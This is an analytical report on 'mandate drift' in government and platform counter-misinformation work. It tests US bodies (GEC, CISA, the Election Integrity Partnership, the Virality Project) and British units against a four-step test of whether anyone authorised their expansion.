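# How counter-misinformation mandates drift, and lessons for AI-run content moderation

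## What counter-misinformation mandates are and how to tell when one has drifted

A counter-misinformation mandate is the stated purpose, subjects, targets and powers of a body or rule that deals with false or misleading information. Governments write them for special units, and social media platforms write them into their rules on what users may post. France's government gave one to a new agency, Viginum, in July 2021. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted decree establishing the French agency to fight foreign disinformation (Viginum)*, the agency's job is to identify foreign digital threats. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, which dates from 2019, had a wider remit. The UK Government's June 2023 *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* describes that remit as content aimed at UK audiences that poses a risk to public health, public safety or national security, and mentions domestic as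 well as foreign actors.

People accept these powers partly because they are limited. A voter who is happy for the state to expose a foreign government's fake accounts may object strongly if the same staff start reporting the voter's own posts. Mandate drift happens when a body or rule is used beyond its stated mandate and those entitled to widen the mandate have not decided to do so.

Research on technology and surveillance describes similar changes. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2018) uses "censorship creep" for the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. Both terms imply criticism. Koops noted that scholars had hardly examined why critics call an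 expansion "function creep" rather than "innovation", and Citron acknowledged that new uses can bring benefits. Critics who say a mandate has drifted therefore need a stronger reason than disliking the new use.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive or harm. *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines malinformation as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. Many official glossaries, including CISA's, use "misinformation" only for false information shared without intent to deceive or harm, so readers of government documents have to check which sense is meant.

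The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Information Disorder* (2022) gives everyday examples. Outdated statistics and satire that readers fail to recognise count as misinformation. Deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and fake reviews count as disinformation. Doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment) counts as malinformation.

Suppose someone posts on election day, "Elm Street polling station closed this morning because of a burst pipe." If no pipe burst and the author misheard a neighbour, the post is misinformation. If the author knows the station is open and wants the other party's voters to stay at home, it is disinformation. Now suppose the pipe did burst and the station closed for forty minutes, reopening at nine. If the author posts at noon and leaves out the reopening to keep those voters away, the post is malinformation, even though every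 word is true. If the author had posted at half past eight to save the neighbours a walk, none of these labels would fit.

A moderator can't tell these cases apart from the text of the post alone, and would have to know what happened at the station and what the author knew and wanted. Sharing makes this harder. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan set out the three-way scheme in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. Their First Draft summary, *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*, points out that the person who creates a message may not be the person who distributes it. If a thousand residents believe the invented burst pipe and pass it on to be helpful, most readers will get the disinformation from people who made an honest mistake.

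The categories are hard to apply, but the Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) says that keeping them apart protects journalism, political speech, error, satire and opinion from improper restriction. It divides disinformation into objective elements (falsity and the potential for harm) and subjective ones (knowledge and intent). An enforcer who drops the subjective elements because they are hard to prove treats people who are honestly mistaken as deceivers.

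Malinformation is the most contested of the labels, and its definition varies. Wardle and Derakhshan, in the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, define it as genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. CISA defines it by missing context and gives the example of a video edited to remove important context. The Department of Homeland Security has used a definition closer to Wardle and Derakhshan's, which the free-speech group FIRE criticizes. FIRE's *Government attempts to label speech misinformation, disinformation, and malinformation* argues that this definition is vague enough to cover campaign advertisements and investigative journalism, since both uncover genuine information about people and publish it for a purpose.

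That objection is hard to answer using the definition alone, because a true story that ends a minister's career may well be private, revealing and damaging. Defenders can reply that a video cut to reverse its speaker's meaning is as deceptive as a forgery, and the Council of Europe study also says that manipulation can rely on true information. But the study finds the manipulation mainly in conduct, such as concealing who is behind a message or amplifying it through covert networks of accounts. This gives defenders a stronger argument than the label does, because whether fifty accounts belong to one operator has a factual answer, while almost any true statement could be faulted for leaving out some context.

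### Who acts, and with what instruments

State units mostly do research and communicate with the public. The British fact sheet lists research into false narratives, replies on social media, public awareness campaigns, and encouraging platforms to promote authoritative sources such as health service pages. The unit could also flag a post, which means reporting it to a platform as a possible breach of its rules. The UK Government allowed this only when the post posed a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and officials judged that it broke the platform's terms. The platform then decided what to do. A minister described this arrangement again in June 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025).

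Switchboarding and jawboning are closely related to flagging. In switchboarding, a government agency forwards other officials' reports about posts to platforms. In jawboning, officials informally pressure a private company to restrict speech. A legal order is a different instrument. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), an order against illegal content must identify the authority behind it, cite a legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and tell the user how to seek redress. An informal flag doesn't have to include any of this, even when it leads to the same removal.

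Outside researchers and contractors collect posts, trace networks of accounts and write reports, either for governments or platforms or on their own initiative. They can also flag posts. They do not decide what stays up, but their findings may influence the people who do.

Platforms hold that power. The Act defines content moderation to include demotion, demonetisation, disabling access, removal and account suspension, "whether automated or not". That phrase is broad enough to cover moderation by a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can read a written rule and apply it to a post. Platforms can also attach labels.

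| Instrument | Who can use it | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | State units, researchers, contractors, platforms | Nothing |
| Public rebuttal | Anyone | It stays up and meets an answer |
| Flagging | State units, researchers, contractors, ordinary users | Nothing, unless the platform acts |
| Labelling | Platforms | It stays up with a notice |
| Demotion | Platforms | Fewer people see it |
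| Demonetisation | Platforms | It stops earning money for its author |
| Removal or account suspension | Platforms, sometimes under a legal order | It disappears, or its author can no longer post |

### Four directions in which a mandate can widen

One way mandates drift is by expanding from foreign speakers to domestic ones, which is hard to prevent because foreign campaigns work through local people. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age*, an essay that defends government action against such campaigns, observes that the foreign role is usually well hidden and that the visible actors are mostly Americans who believe they are fully self-motivated. The essay argues that sanctions should fall on the state sponsor, not the citizen, because citizens have First Amendment rights and foreign powers do not. It also recalls that the government failed to keep the two separate during the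 Vietnam War, when fear of a foreign hand in the antiwar movement led to unconstitutional surveillance of Americans. The Council of Europe study adds that speakers do not automatically lose legal protection by echoing a narrative from a foreign campaign, and that calling a domestic actor a foreign "proxy" should require strict legal criteria.

A mandate can also spread from one subject to others. Staff who know how to track false claims about elections can track false claims about a disease with much the same software and the same contacts at platforms. Citron describes a similar expansion outside speech policy. Fusion centres, in which US federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, began as a response to terrorism and came to cover all crimes, threats and hazards. In her judgement, the expansion added little security, reduced privacy, chilled speech and drew resources away from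 the centres' core work.

Changing a single word may widen a mandate from deliberate deception to error or to true but misleading statements. If a rule against disinformation becomes a rule against misinformation, intent no longer matters, and the rule covers the resident who misheard a neighbour about Elm Street. If the rule then expands to malinformation, truth is no longer a defence. Citron argues that even without a change of wording, vague terms are open to revision and expansion when no clear guidelines and examples define them.

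The remaining direction of drift is down the table above, from observing to restricting. The British fact sheet covers two units at different points in the table. The Rapid Response Unit, which closed in August 2022, summarised media coverage for other departments and, the UK Government says, never had any contact with social media companies. The Counter Disinformation Unit did refer posts to them. If a unit with a mandate only to summarise press coverage began sending links to platforms, it would gain a new power, even if it kept reading the same material.

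### A test for drift

The test has four steps:

1. State the founding text.
2. State the later practice.
3. Ask whether someone entitled to widen the mandate did so openly.
4. Ask whether the new use still serves the original purpose.

The founding text may be a statute, a decree, a board resolution or a published platform rule, but sometimes there is very little to find. The charity Carnegie UK complained that Britain's counter-disinformation units had no statutory basis and no oversight. In October 2025 a parliamentary question asked for the statutory basis of the Counter Disinformation Unit, which the government had renamed the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. In the answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), the minister named none and referred to a remit that ministers keep under review. An answer that June, also recorded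 by Parallel Parliament, had described the remit as online narratives about national security and public safety where ministers agree that false information poses a high risk to UK audiences. Where no statute exists, the earliest official statement of the remit has to serve as the founding text.

The best evidence of later practice is the messages staff sent to platforms, the contracts they signed, and the posts they acted on. A mission statement is less reliable because it can stay the same for years while the work changes, and the reverse can also happen.

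Who may widen a mandate depends on who made it. A legislature can amend its own statute, and a platform's leadership can rewrite the platform's rules. Ministers can widen a remit that rests only on their own authority, but openness matters more in that case, because nobody outside can hold them to a limit they have changed in private. Neither a manager's approval nor the silence of an overseer who never heard of the change counts as a decision by the legislature.

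The original purpose has to be stated as specifically as it is in the founding text. A purpose as broad as "protecting democracy" would justify nearly anything, unlike "correcting foreign governments' false claims about how to vote."

Suppose a parliament creates an Election Information Unit with that purpose and gives it the power to research such claims and rebut them in public. Two years later, the foreign campaigns switch from written posts to recordings in a cloned voice that give the wrong polling date. The unit hires audio specialists and rebuts the recordings. This is a reasonable adaptation to a changed threat. The technique is new, but the speakers, the subject, the kind of speech and the unit's powers are the same, so parliament doesn't need to vote again.

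Then an epidemic begins, and after a public debate parliament votes to let the unit also rebut foreign governments' false claims about vaccines. This is authorised expansion. The new subject has nothing to do with voting, so the unit's original purpose cannot justify the work, but parliament's decision can. Critics may still think the expansion is a bad idea, but they know that parliament is responsible for it.

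Now suppose that, without a vote, the unit's staff start sending platforms lists of posts in which residents complain that postal voting is insecure. This is drift in three ways, because the posts come from domestic speakers, many of them express opinion or honest error, and the unit has moved from rebuttal to flagging. The staff may sincerely believe that they are protecting the election, but it is still drift because no vote authorized the change.

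Some cases are borderline, such as when a resident repeats, in good faith, a false polling date that a foreign government invented. If the unit rebuts the date without mentioning the resident, it is doing its job. If it asks the platform to take down the resident's post, it is using a power meant for foreign states against a resident, and it needs permission to do that.

An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that function creep is how they normally operate. If so, drift in an automated moderator is unsurprising. The argument explains why expansion is likely but not whether anyone authorised it, which makes the third step of the test more important.

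### Narrower mandates, and wide ones that restrict nobody

Expansion is not inevitable. Citron cites PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that matches images against a database of known child sexual abuse material. The database had not been used to censor anything else. She contrasts such material with terrorist content, a much vaguer category.

Mandates and practices also shrink. The archived December 2020 version of CISA's *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force* listed "domestic extremist groups" alongside foreign actors, but the agency's later page lists only foreign actors. In Britain, Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that published *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed*, reported that government flags to platforms had fallen by 95% since it published its investigation into the government's counter-disinformation units. The group opposes flagging, so it had little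 reason to understate how much remained. The figure does not show whether the investigation caused the fall or there was less to flag.

A wide mandate does not prove censorship either. A unit that may study any subject or speaker but may only publish replies removes nothing, while a unit confined to one subject can silence many people if platforms treat its flags as instructions. In *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning*, written about a US Supreme Court case over government contact with platforms, Moses (2024) insists on separating censorship from routine content moderation. Even FIRE, a firm critic of government work in this field, accepts that officials often have the authority to answer false claims in public and may have a responsibility to counter foreign state campaigns. It condemns pressure on private companies to suppress speech. Such pressure can do more harm under a broad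 mandate because it can affect more speakers and subjects, but the evidence of censorship has to come from what officials asked for and what platforms did in response.

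## Testing the record of United States federal bodies

Congressional investigators, auditors and litigants have uncovered a lot of evidence about American counter-misinformation work, including emails, award records and sworn testimony. Republican majorities in the House and Senate wrote the most detailed cases against this work, and the people involved in it wrote the most detailed replies.

The argument centres on three federal bodies and two outside projects. The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) countered foreign propaganda. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had a small team working on election falsehoods, and DHS briefly had a Disinformation Governance Board. The Election Integrity Partnership and its successor, the Virality Project, were coalitions of universities and research groups. The table shows the drift test result for each.

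| Body | Documented widening | Inferred | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEC | From terrorist messaging to foreign state propaganda, by statute | From foreign to American speakers, through organisations it supported | Whether GEC is responsible for what those organisations did with other money |
| CISA | From foreign to domestic speakers, and from elections to Covid-19 and 5G | That platforms felt bound to act on its reports | Whether the law allowed the work |
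| Governance Board | None | That it would have extended DHS's reach over domestic speech | Whether it would have had any power over speech |
| Election Integrity Partnership | None, because its scope included domestic speech from the start | That CISA used it to do what CISA could not | Whether CISA commissioned it |
| Virality Project | From elections to vaccines, and from false claims to opinion in its monitoring | That federal agencies used it to restrict speech | How often it flagged true posts |

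### The Global Engagement Center

In March 2016 President Obama ordered the State Department to set up the Global Engagement Center (GEC) to lead the government's counter-terrorist messaging to foreign publics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024), Congress extended GEC's mandate by statute in December 2016 to cover propaganda and disinformation from foreign states as well as non-state groups. In 2018 Congress also required GEC to lead and direct other agencies' work in this field.

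Congress authorised this expansion in a public law, so the right comparison for GEC's later work is the wider text of December 2016, not the original order. In one respect GEC did less than the law required, since State Department inspectors found in 2022 that it was still supporting other agencies' efforts rather than directing them.

The dispute is about how the Global Engagement Center (GEC) spent its money. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020) covers fiscal year 2018, when GEC received about $98.7 million, including $20 million from the Department of Defense. GEC issued 39 grants and cooperative agreements worth $58.6 million. The auditors found that the stated purpose of all but one fell within GEC's mandate.

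That finding helps GEC less than it seems to, because a stated purpose describes planned work, and GEC's files for that year were weaker evidence of what recipients did. The auditors examined ten awards closely and found that nine of the monitoring plans lacked required elements. Four of the ten recipients had submitted performance reports that described activities without linking them to any measure of performance. GEC did not have enough experienced staff to supervise the awards, although it hired more during the audit and accepted all five recommendations.

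Critics' best-known examples are NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that scores sites for their risk of carrying disinformation. GEC supported both, and both have rated American outlets. Advertisers can use the ratings to decide where not to spend, so a low score may reduce a publisher's income even though it doesn't remove any content. Some American publishers with low scores argued that the State Department was helping to cut off their income.

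Several groups sued over GEC's partnerships, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the conduct they complained of was allegedly unrelated to the GEC grants. If GEC pays for a tool to track Russian outlets and the supplier uses other money to rate American ones, GEC has not widened its own mandate. Critics can reply that public support gives the supplier credibility as well as money, and that both help it sell the American ratings. The terms of each award and a record of the spending would largely settle the matter, but the auditors' findings give little confidence that GEC kept good enough records.

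### CISA's task force and its successor

CISA inherited its counter-disinformation work from the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force, which Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen set up in 2018 to deal with disinformation about election infrastructure. Congress created CISA that November and gave it two main functions, cybersecurity and the security of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure already included election systems.

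*DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, reports that in 2018 CISA was already notifying platforms or law enforcement when disinformation about voting appeared on social media. Flagging was therefore part of CISA's practice from the start rather than something it drifted into later.

In January 2021 CISA turned the task force into a team to counter misinformation, disinformation and malinformation in general, with 15 part-time and full-time staff. Officials told the auditors that the change allowed more flexibility and that the team countered "all types of disinformation, to be responsive to current events". The auditors credit the team with a Covid-19 toolkit, and CISA's educational material also came to cover vaccines and 5G mobile networks. One official cited vaccine hesitancy as an example of what CISA was building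 national resilience against.

It is therefore on record that CISA widened its work from elections to other subjects, but the auditors' examples are of public education and do not show CISA sending platforms lists of posts about vaccines. CISA could also reasonably defend some of the new subjects, since mobile networks and hospitals are critical infrastructure. But an agency that may act whenever a rumour could affect a hospital, a bank or a power station can act on a very wide range of rumours. Jen Easterly, CISA's director from 2021, widened that range further when she called "cognitive infrastructure" the most critical infrastructure.

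The change from foreign to domestic speakers came before the new name. Brian Scully, who led both teams, testified that CISA forwarded reports to platforms without checking whether a post came from a foreign or a domestic source. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, written under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, quotes the testimony at length. It also quotes Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre and, like Scully, had no reason to invent his account. Kolasky wrote that the agency disbanded the task force because false information from "both foreign and domestic bad actors" threatened security.

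However, the dates do not fit the committee's main claim. The committee blames the Biden administration in its report's subtitle for converting CISA, but the emails it reproduces come from the 2020 election, when a Trump appointee ran the agency. The reorganisation in January 2021 renamed an existing practice.

One test is whether anyone entitled to widen the mandate did so. When the committee asked DHS for the statutory basis of the work, DHS took four months to answer and cited no provision. Geoffrey Hale, who supervised Scully, told committee staff that he could not cite the code because he was not a lawyer, but that CISA had consistently stayed within its authority. The Election Integrity Partnership, which worked with CISA in 2020, says that Trump administration lawyers reviewed the relationship and found it compatible with CISA's powers. That approval suggests good faith, but it was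 not a decision by Congress.

The most damaging evidence on this point comes from CISA's own partners in the Election Integrity Partnership. Their report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), states that no federal agency had a focus on, or authority over, election misinformation from domestic sources. The partners saw this as a gap that should be filled. If they were right about the law, CISA's handling of domestic posts was drift, whatever its merits.

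Defenders of the wider mandate have a strong practical argument. A false polling date keeps voters at home whether it comes from Russia or Ohio, and a local election official who sees one cannot wait for an intelligence agency to trace the account. Even Dan Bishop, the Republican who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Censorship Laundering* (2023), said that posting incorrect voting locations to stop people voting would never be acceptable. He objected to "mission creep" from foreign campaigns to Americans' own arguments. The senior Democrat, Glenn Ivey, answered that domestic falsehoods, including the claim that Donald Trump won in 2020, were a threat to democracy that the committee should examine. Ivey's point explains why officials wanted a wider mandate, but Congress did not openly grant one, although it could have.

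### What CISA sent to platforms

Switchboarding in 2020 worked through ordinary email. In one exchange that the Senate Commerce Committee reproduces, a Maryland election official sent Scully a few tweets about postal ballots, and Scully forwarded them to Twitter. Twitter replied that it would escalate them and later confirmed that it had acted on them for breaking its policies.

The DHS Office of Inspector General reprints the disclaimer that CISA attached to its emails. In it, CISA told platforms that it had not originated the information, that it "neither has nor seeks the ability to remove or edit" posts, and that it was making no recommendation about what to do. It promised to take no action, favourable or unfavourable, because of a platform's decision, but warned that it might share the information with law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

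The disclaimer is good evidence against the claim that CISA gave orders, but weaker evidence that the emails made no difference. Scully accepted that platforms would not otherwise have moderated the posts that CISA brought to their attention, and an email from the department responsible for national security may influence a platform even if it contains no request. The Senate committee goes further, saying that CISA "directly instructed" companies to moderate particular content. It relies on a summary by a lawyer for Twitter, who listed occasions when CISA raised "direct concerns" or forwarded an official's email and Twitter took action. The summary is evidence that CISA was more than a neutral relay, since it raised concerns of its own as well as forwarding other people's, but it does not describe an instruction.

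CISA kept a tracker but did not give it to the committee, so nobody outside the agency can say how many posts were involved. The inspector general also noted that CISA may not collect and share disinformation from social media if this disadvantages people with a particular viewpoint. The tracker would have helped to check whether CISA respected that limit.

CISA stopped switchboarding in 2022. Scully said this was because the work took too many resources, not because it raised a constitutional problem. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that helps state and local election offices with security, kept forwarding reports. The end of switchboarding therefore reduced CISA's role but did little to change what reached the platforms. The Senate committee puts the Center's federal funding, mostly from DHS, at $38.1 million in 2022 and $43 million in 2023, although that money also paid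 for cybersecurity work.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

In April 2022, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told a House committee that his department had established a Disinformation Governance Board, whose charter he had signed in February. The board was to coordinate and set common standards for work that parts of the department already did. The department said the board would have no operational powers.

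The name alone alarmed many people, and opponents compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three weeks after the announcement, the press reported that DHS had paused it. Mayorkas closed it in August, after the department's advisory council concluded that DHS did not need such a board.

The board cannot be counted as a case of drift because it has no later practice to compare with its charter. Any account of what it might have become is inference. Bishop argued that DHS documents showed CISA wanting to target subjects as varied as racial justice, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and financial markets, and he treated the board as part of the same ambition. In its reply to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department described much more modest work, such as border officials rebutting smugglers' false promises to migrants and emergency managers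 correcting rumours that might stop disaster victims from claiming aid.

The inspector general's report, published that same August, helps explain why officials wanted a coordinating body. The auditors complained that DHS had no unified strategy for disinformation from foreign and domestic sources. They wrote that each part of the department had different legal limits, so none could address every threat, and that a department-wide strategy would help in "addressing these limitations". That phrase could mean dividing the work so that each office stayed within its own powers, or pooling powers to reach speech that no office could reach alone. A secretary can divide the work without anyone's approval, but needs Congress to pool powers that way. DHS did not publish the charter when Mayorkas signed it, so critics had to guess which approach it described.

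### The Election Integrity Partnership

The Election Integrity Partnership began on 26 July 2020, a hundred days before the presidential election. Its members were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. At its busiest it had 120 analysts.

The partnership's founding text is a table of four categories that defined its scope. Procedural interference included false voting dates and bad advice on signing a postal ballot. Participation interference covered attempts to deter voters, for example with false reports of long queues. Fraud meant encouraging people to break the rules, such as by offering to buy votes. Delegitimisation covered false or misleading claims used to discredit the result. Claims about candidates' character or conduct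 were out of scope, and the partnership says it had no part in the argument over how platforms should treat the story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

Each suspected case became a ticket. A junior analyst archived the posts, looked for an outside fact-check and decided whether the case was in scope. A senior analyst traced its origin and spread, and a manager could then bring in a platform or an election official. *The Long Fuse* describes one ticket from October 2020, when a civil society group reported a Facebook message giving voters advice that did not apply everywhere, though the researchers considered the message well-intentioned. An analyst found people copying it word for word. A senior colleague alerted Facebook and Twitter, a manager informed the Center for Internet Security, and the team monitored the ticket until the platforms replied.

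The partnership processed 639 tickets that were in scope:

- **Who reported them.** Its own analysts opened 79% and the Center for Internet Security 16%. The rest came from groups that included GEC, the Democratic National Committee and the civil rights organisation NAACP.
- **What they were about.** Delegitimisation accounted for 72%, procedural interference for 21% and participation interference for 15%, with some tickets in more than one category. Fewer than 1% related to foreign interference.
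- **What platforms did.** Platforms acted on 35% of the web addresses reported to them. They labelled 21% and put 1% behind a warning. Another 13% had disappeared.

The 35% figure is imprecise. The researchers checked the posts' addresses in December 2020 and could not tell whether a platform had removed a post or its author had deleted it. They also could not detect demotion. Some of the posts might have come down without any report, so the figure does not measure the partnership's influence.

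Critics have used much larger numbers. The Senate Commerce Committee says the partnership sent platforms over 600 tickets and calls them requests to remove content. By the partnership's count, only 363 tickets tagged any outside organisation, and some of those were for information or fact-checking. Bishop spoke of 22 million tweets and retweets "subject to censorship", whereas the tickets contained 4,832 web addresses. The lower figure could undercount the posts affected, because the addresses were often examples of a wider story and a platform could then find and restrict similar posts.

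The partnership did not drift from its own mandate. Domestic speakers were in scope from the first day, and analysts turned cases away. The Democratic National Committee sent four reports. One was about several websites full of extreme political content, and the analysts discarded most of that material as out of scope. In July 2020, the partnership also invited the Republican National Committee to take part but got no reply.

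The mandate was wide, however. Unlike a false polling date, an accusation of fraud with "inaccurate or missing evidence", the example given for delegitimisation, often has no official answer, at least on the day. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of tickets, partly because some false claims were too obscure to attract one. They judged that 49% of tickets involved exaggerating a real or supposed problem, which many people would call ordinary political speech.

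It is less clear whether CISA used the partnership to get round its own limits. The idea came from four Stanford students who were interns at CISA, and the organisers presented it to CISA on 9 July 2020. The Maine Wire, reporting on a House Judiciary investigation, quotes an email from that month in which a partnership member wrote that the project existed "at the request of DHS/CISA". The partnership says it assembled the coalition "in consultation with CISA". The two accounts are closer than they sound, since the students belonged to both Stanford and CISA. At Bishop's hearing, the committee played a recording in which Alex Stamos, the head of the Stanford group, said that CISA lacked the funding and legal authority for such work and that the project tried to fill the gap.

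Bishop took this as an admission that the government had arranged for others to do what it could not. But private researchers don't need a statute to read and report public posts, so a gap in CISA's powers doesn't limit them. It therefore matters who chose the posts. The Election Integrity Partnership replied in a public statement that CISA sent it no examples of misinformation, that it reported nothing to platforms on CISA's behalf, and that its own leaders decided what was in scope.

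The first of those claims is narrower than it may appear, because 101 tickets came from the Center for Internet Security, which DHS funded and which passed on reports from election officials. Scully also testified that CISA discussed with both organisations how to avoid sending platforms duplicate reports. The evidence therefore shows close coordination, but not direction by CISA. GEC's role is less clear. Its statute limited it to foreign propaganda, and the smaller contributors together supplied only about 5% of tickets, so GEC's tickets may or may not have been among the few with a foreign element.

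The partnership's funding is weaker evidence for the critics' case. The Senate committee says that the Biden administration funded the partnership to make it "a true extension of the state", and cites a $3 million National Science Foundation grant to the two universities. The foundation awarded the grant in August 2021, so it cannot have paid for flagging in 2020. The partnership says that philanthropic grants paid for most of its operations, that outside experts reviewed the application and that the grant supported research. But the partnership continued its work in the 2022 election, and the grant was partly for developing rapid-response methods like the partnership's own, so research and operations were not completely separate.

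### The Virality Project

In December 2020 the same four organisations noticed that people were spreading false claims about Covid-19 vaccines with tactics familiar from the election. With new partners at New York University and the National Conference on Citizenship, they formed the Virality Project. The project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022) defines its scope as vaccine safety, efficacy and necessity, development and distribution, and conspiracy theories. The project excluded lockdowns, masks, false cures and the severity of the disease.

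Vaccines lay outside the election project's purpose, but the organisations were free to choose their own research and started a separate project with its own scope, so for them this was an authorised expansion. The new project built ties with other federal bodies, the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which have a much clearer interest in vaccines than CISA does. It sent out 31 weekly briefings, whose readers included 88 public health partners in 34 organisations, and six platforms dealt with its tickets.

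Vaccines also changed the kind of speech that analysts examined. The researchers admit that the truth was often still unclear during the pandemic. Doctors told them about new findings, such as the link between some of the vaccines and rare cases of heart inflammation. An early post claiming such a link might have looked like a standard safety myth and later turned out to be partly right. Analysts also searched for terms related to "medical freedom", which they filed under vaccine distribution. Whether an employer should be able to require a vaccine is a question of values that a fact-check can't settle.

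A briefing from June 2021 shows how far the monitoring reached. Among the week's events, the Virality Project (2021) listed a viral statement by the American football player Cole Beasley explaining his personal decision not to get vaccinated, and a congressman's use of a Cleveland Clinic study. Both speakers were American. One could reasonably defend including them as a form of research, since a health official who knows what patients have been reading can prepare an answer.

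The defence fails if analysts sent the same kind of material to platforms as a possible violation. Network Affects' *The Virality Project was a government front to coordinate censorship*, by a critic who examined the project's tickets, says that they often did. One ticket alerted platforms to criticism of the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme, which was offering free doughnuts to vaccinated customers. The project says that platforms reviewed what it flagged and acted under their own policies. That answers the charge that it gave platforms orders, but not the charge that it should not have flagged a complaint about a doughnut promotion. One ticket cannot show how common such cases were. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the tickets, a judgement on whether each post was false when the analysts flagged it, and a record of what the platform did next.

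## Testing the record of bodies in Britain, the European Union, Brazil and Singapore

In the United States, the test for drift depended largely on what Congress had authorised. Other constitutions assign that decision differently. British ministers can create and redirect a unit without a statute. In the EU, national leaders asked for a team to answer Russian propaganda, and regulators later gave legal weight to a code that platforms had joined voluntarily. Brazil's highest courts largely defined their own powers, while Singapore's parliament gave ministers very wide powers at the start.

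### Britain's unit, from elections to Covid-19

The British government set up a disinformation policy team in March 2018, after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, as Russia spread stories to deny its part in it. A year later the culture department formed the Counter Disinformation Cell, which became the Counter Disinformation Unit. The fullest official account is a witness statement to Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry by the senior civil servant who oversaw the unit during the pandemic (Storey, 2024). Officials tested the cell's structure on an imaginary general election, tried it out during the 2019 European elections and used it again for the general election that December. They planned to assemble it only at times of heightened risk.

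The closest thing to a founding text is a letter Downing Street sent to departments before the cell was created. It made the Culture Secretary responsible for the "direction, focus and principles of domestic policy" on disinformation and asked the department to consider "the wider problem of online manipulation". Elections were the cell's first subject, but the passage Storey quotes does not mention them or limit the cell to them.

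The department reassembled the cell for Covid-19 on 5 March 2020, and the government announced the work in a press release later that month. Ministers had set the mandate and were entitled to widen it, so the new subject was an authorised expansion. That is an easy standard to meet, because ministers were changing a limit they had set themselves.

Two other changes attracted less notice. During 2020 the temporary cell became a permanent unit, so it no longer needed a new reason to start work, and it began to cover a wider range of speech. In 2018 the government had wanted to stop people spreading misleading information for political, personal or financial gain. During the pandemic the staff also covered honest mistakes because, as Storey explains, they could not easily judge the intent behind a post.

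The unit's limits were also less settled than ministers later suggested. Storey names public health, public safety and national security as the only harms within its remit, but also says the cell's remit in March 2020 included disinformation aimed at "the UK's reputation", which a government can easily confuse with its own.

### Monitoring the government's critics

Most of what the public knows about the unit's monitoring comes from subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. The director of Big Brother Watch described the results in evidence to the same inquiry (Carlo, 2024). In May 2020 the unit recorded that David Davis, a Conservative MP, and others had been "highly critical of the government". Davis had been questioning the model behind the first lockdown.

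The unit also paid Logically, a company that monitors social media with AI tools, about £1.9 million under three contracts. Logically's staff listed a tweet in which Carlo compared vaccine passports with compulsory vaccination as a possible breach of Twitter's rules. In another report, they included her colleague's link to a petition against the passports that more than 275,000 people had signed on Parliament's website. Carlo also names Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, who both later became prime minister, among those whose comments the unit or similar government teams recorded.

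In its defence, the government says the staff searched for subjects, not people. Anyone who searches public posts for "lockdown" will find critics of lockdown. Storey says that criticism of policy was not the unit's focus, that harm to the government's political agenda was outside its remit, and that staff could not refer posts by parliamentarians or journalists to platforms. A second official reviewed every proposed referral. The threat was also real, because people damaged mobile phone masts after reading that 5G caused Covid-19.

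This defence works better for flagging than for monitoring. Nothing in the disclosed documents shows that officials sent Davis's posts to a platform, and Carlo cannot tell whether anyone forwarded hers. But an analyst has to choose to write an entry in a report, which is not true of a search result. The entry on Davis describes him as critical without identifying anything false. Recording him as part of counter-disinformation work was therefore drift, by the government's own description of the remit.

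The written safeguards also came late. Officials began drafting a single compliance policy in autumn 2021 and settled its wording in March 2023, two months after Big Brother Watch published its investigation. Storey says the policy put existing practice into writing. That may be true, but outsiders have little way to check what the practice was in 2020.

### What the British units flagged

Twitter's figures are the best evidence on referrals. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) reports that Twitter found only 42% of the posts the unit referred broke its rules. Staff were supposed to refer a post only if they had judged that it broke those rules, so they were either careless or reading the rules more strictly than Twitter. The figure also supports the government's case, because Twitter turned down most of the reports.

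The unit also encouraged platforms to change their rules when new kinds of content fell outside them, as it did over 5G. Storey presents this as sensible co-operation in an emergency, and in the case of the phone masts it probably was. But it weakens the requirement that a post must break a platform's rules, because officials can ask for a wider rule and then report posts under it.

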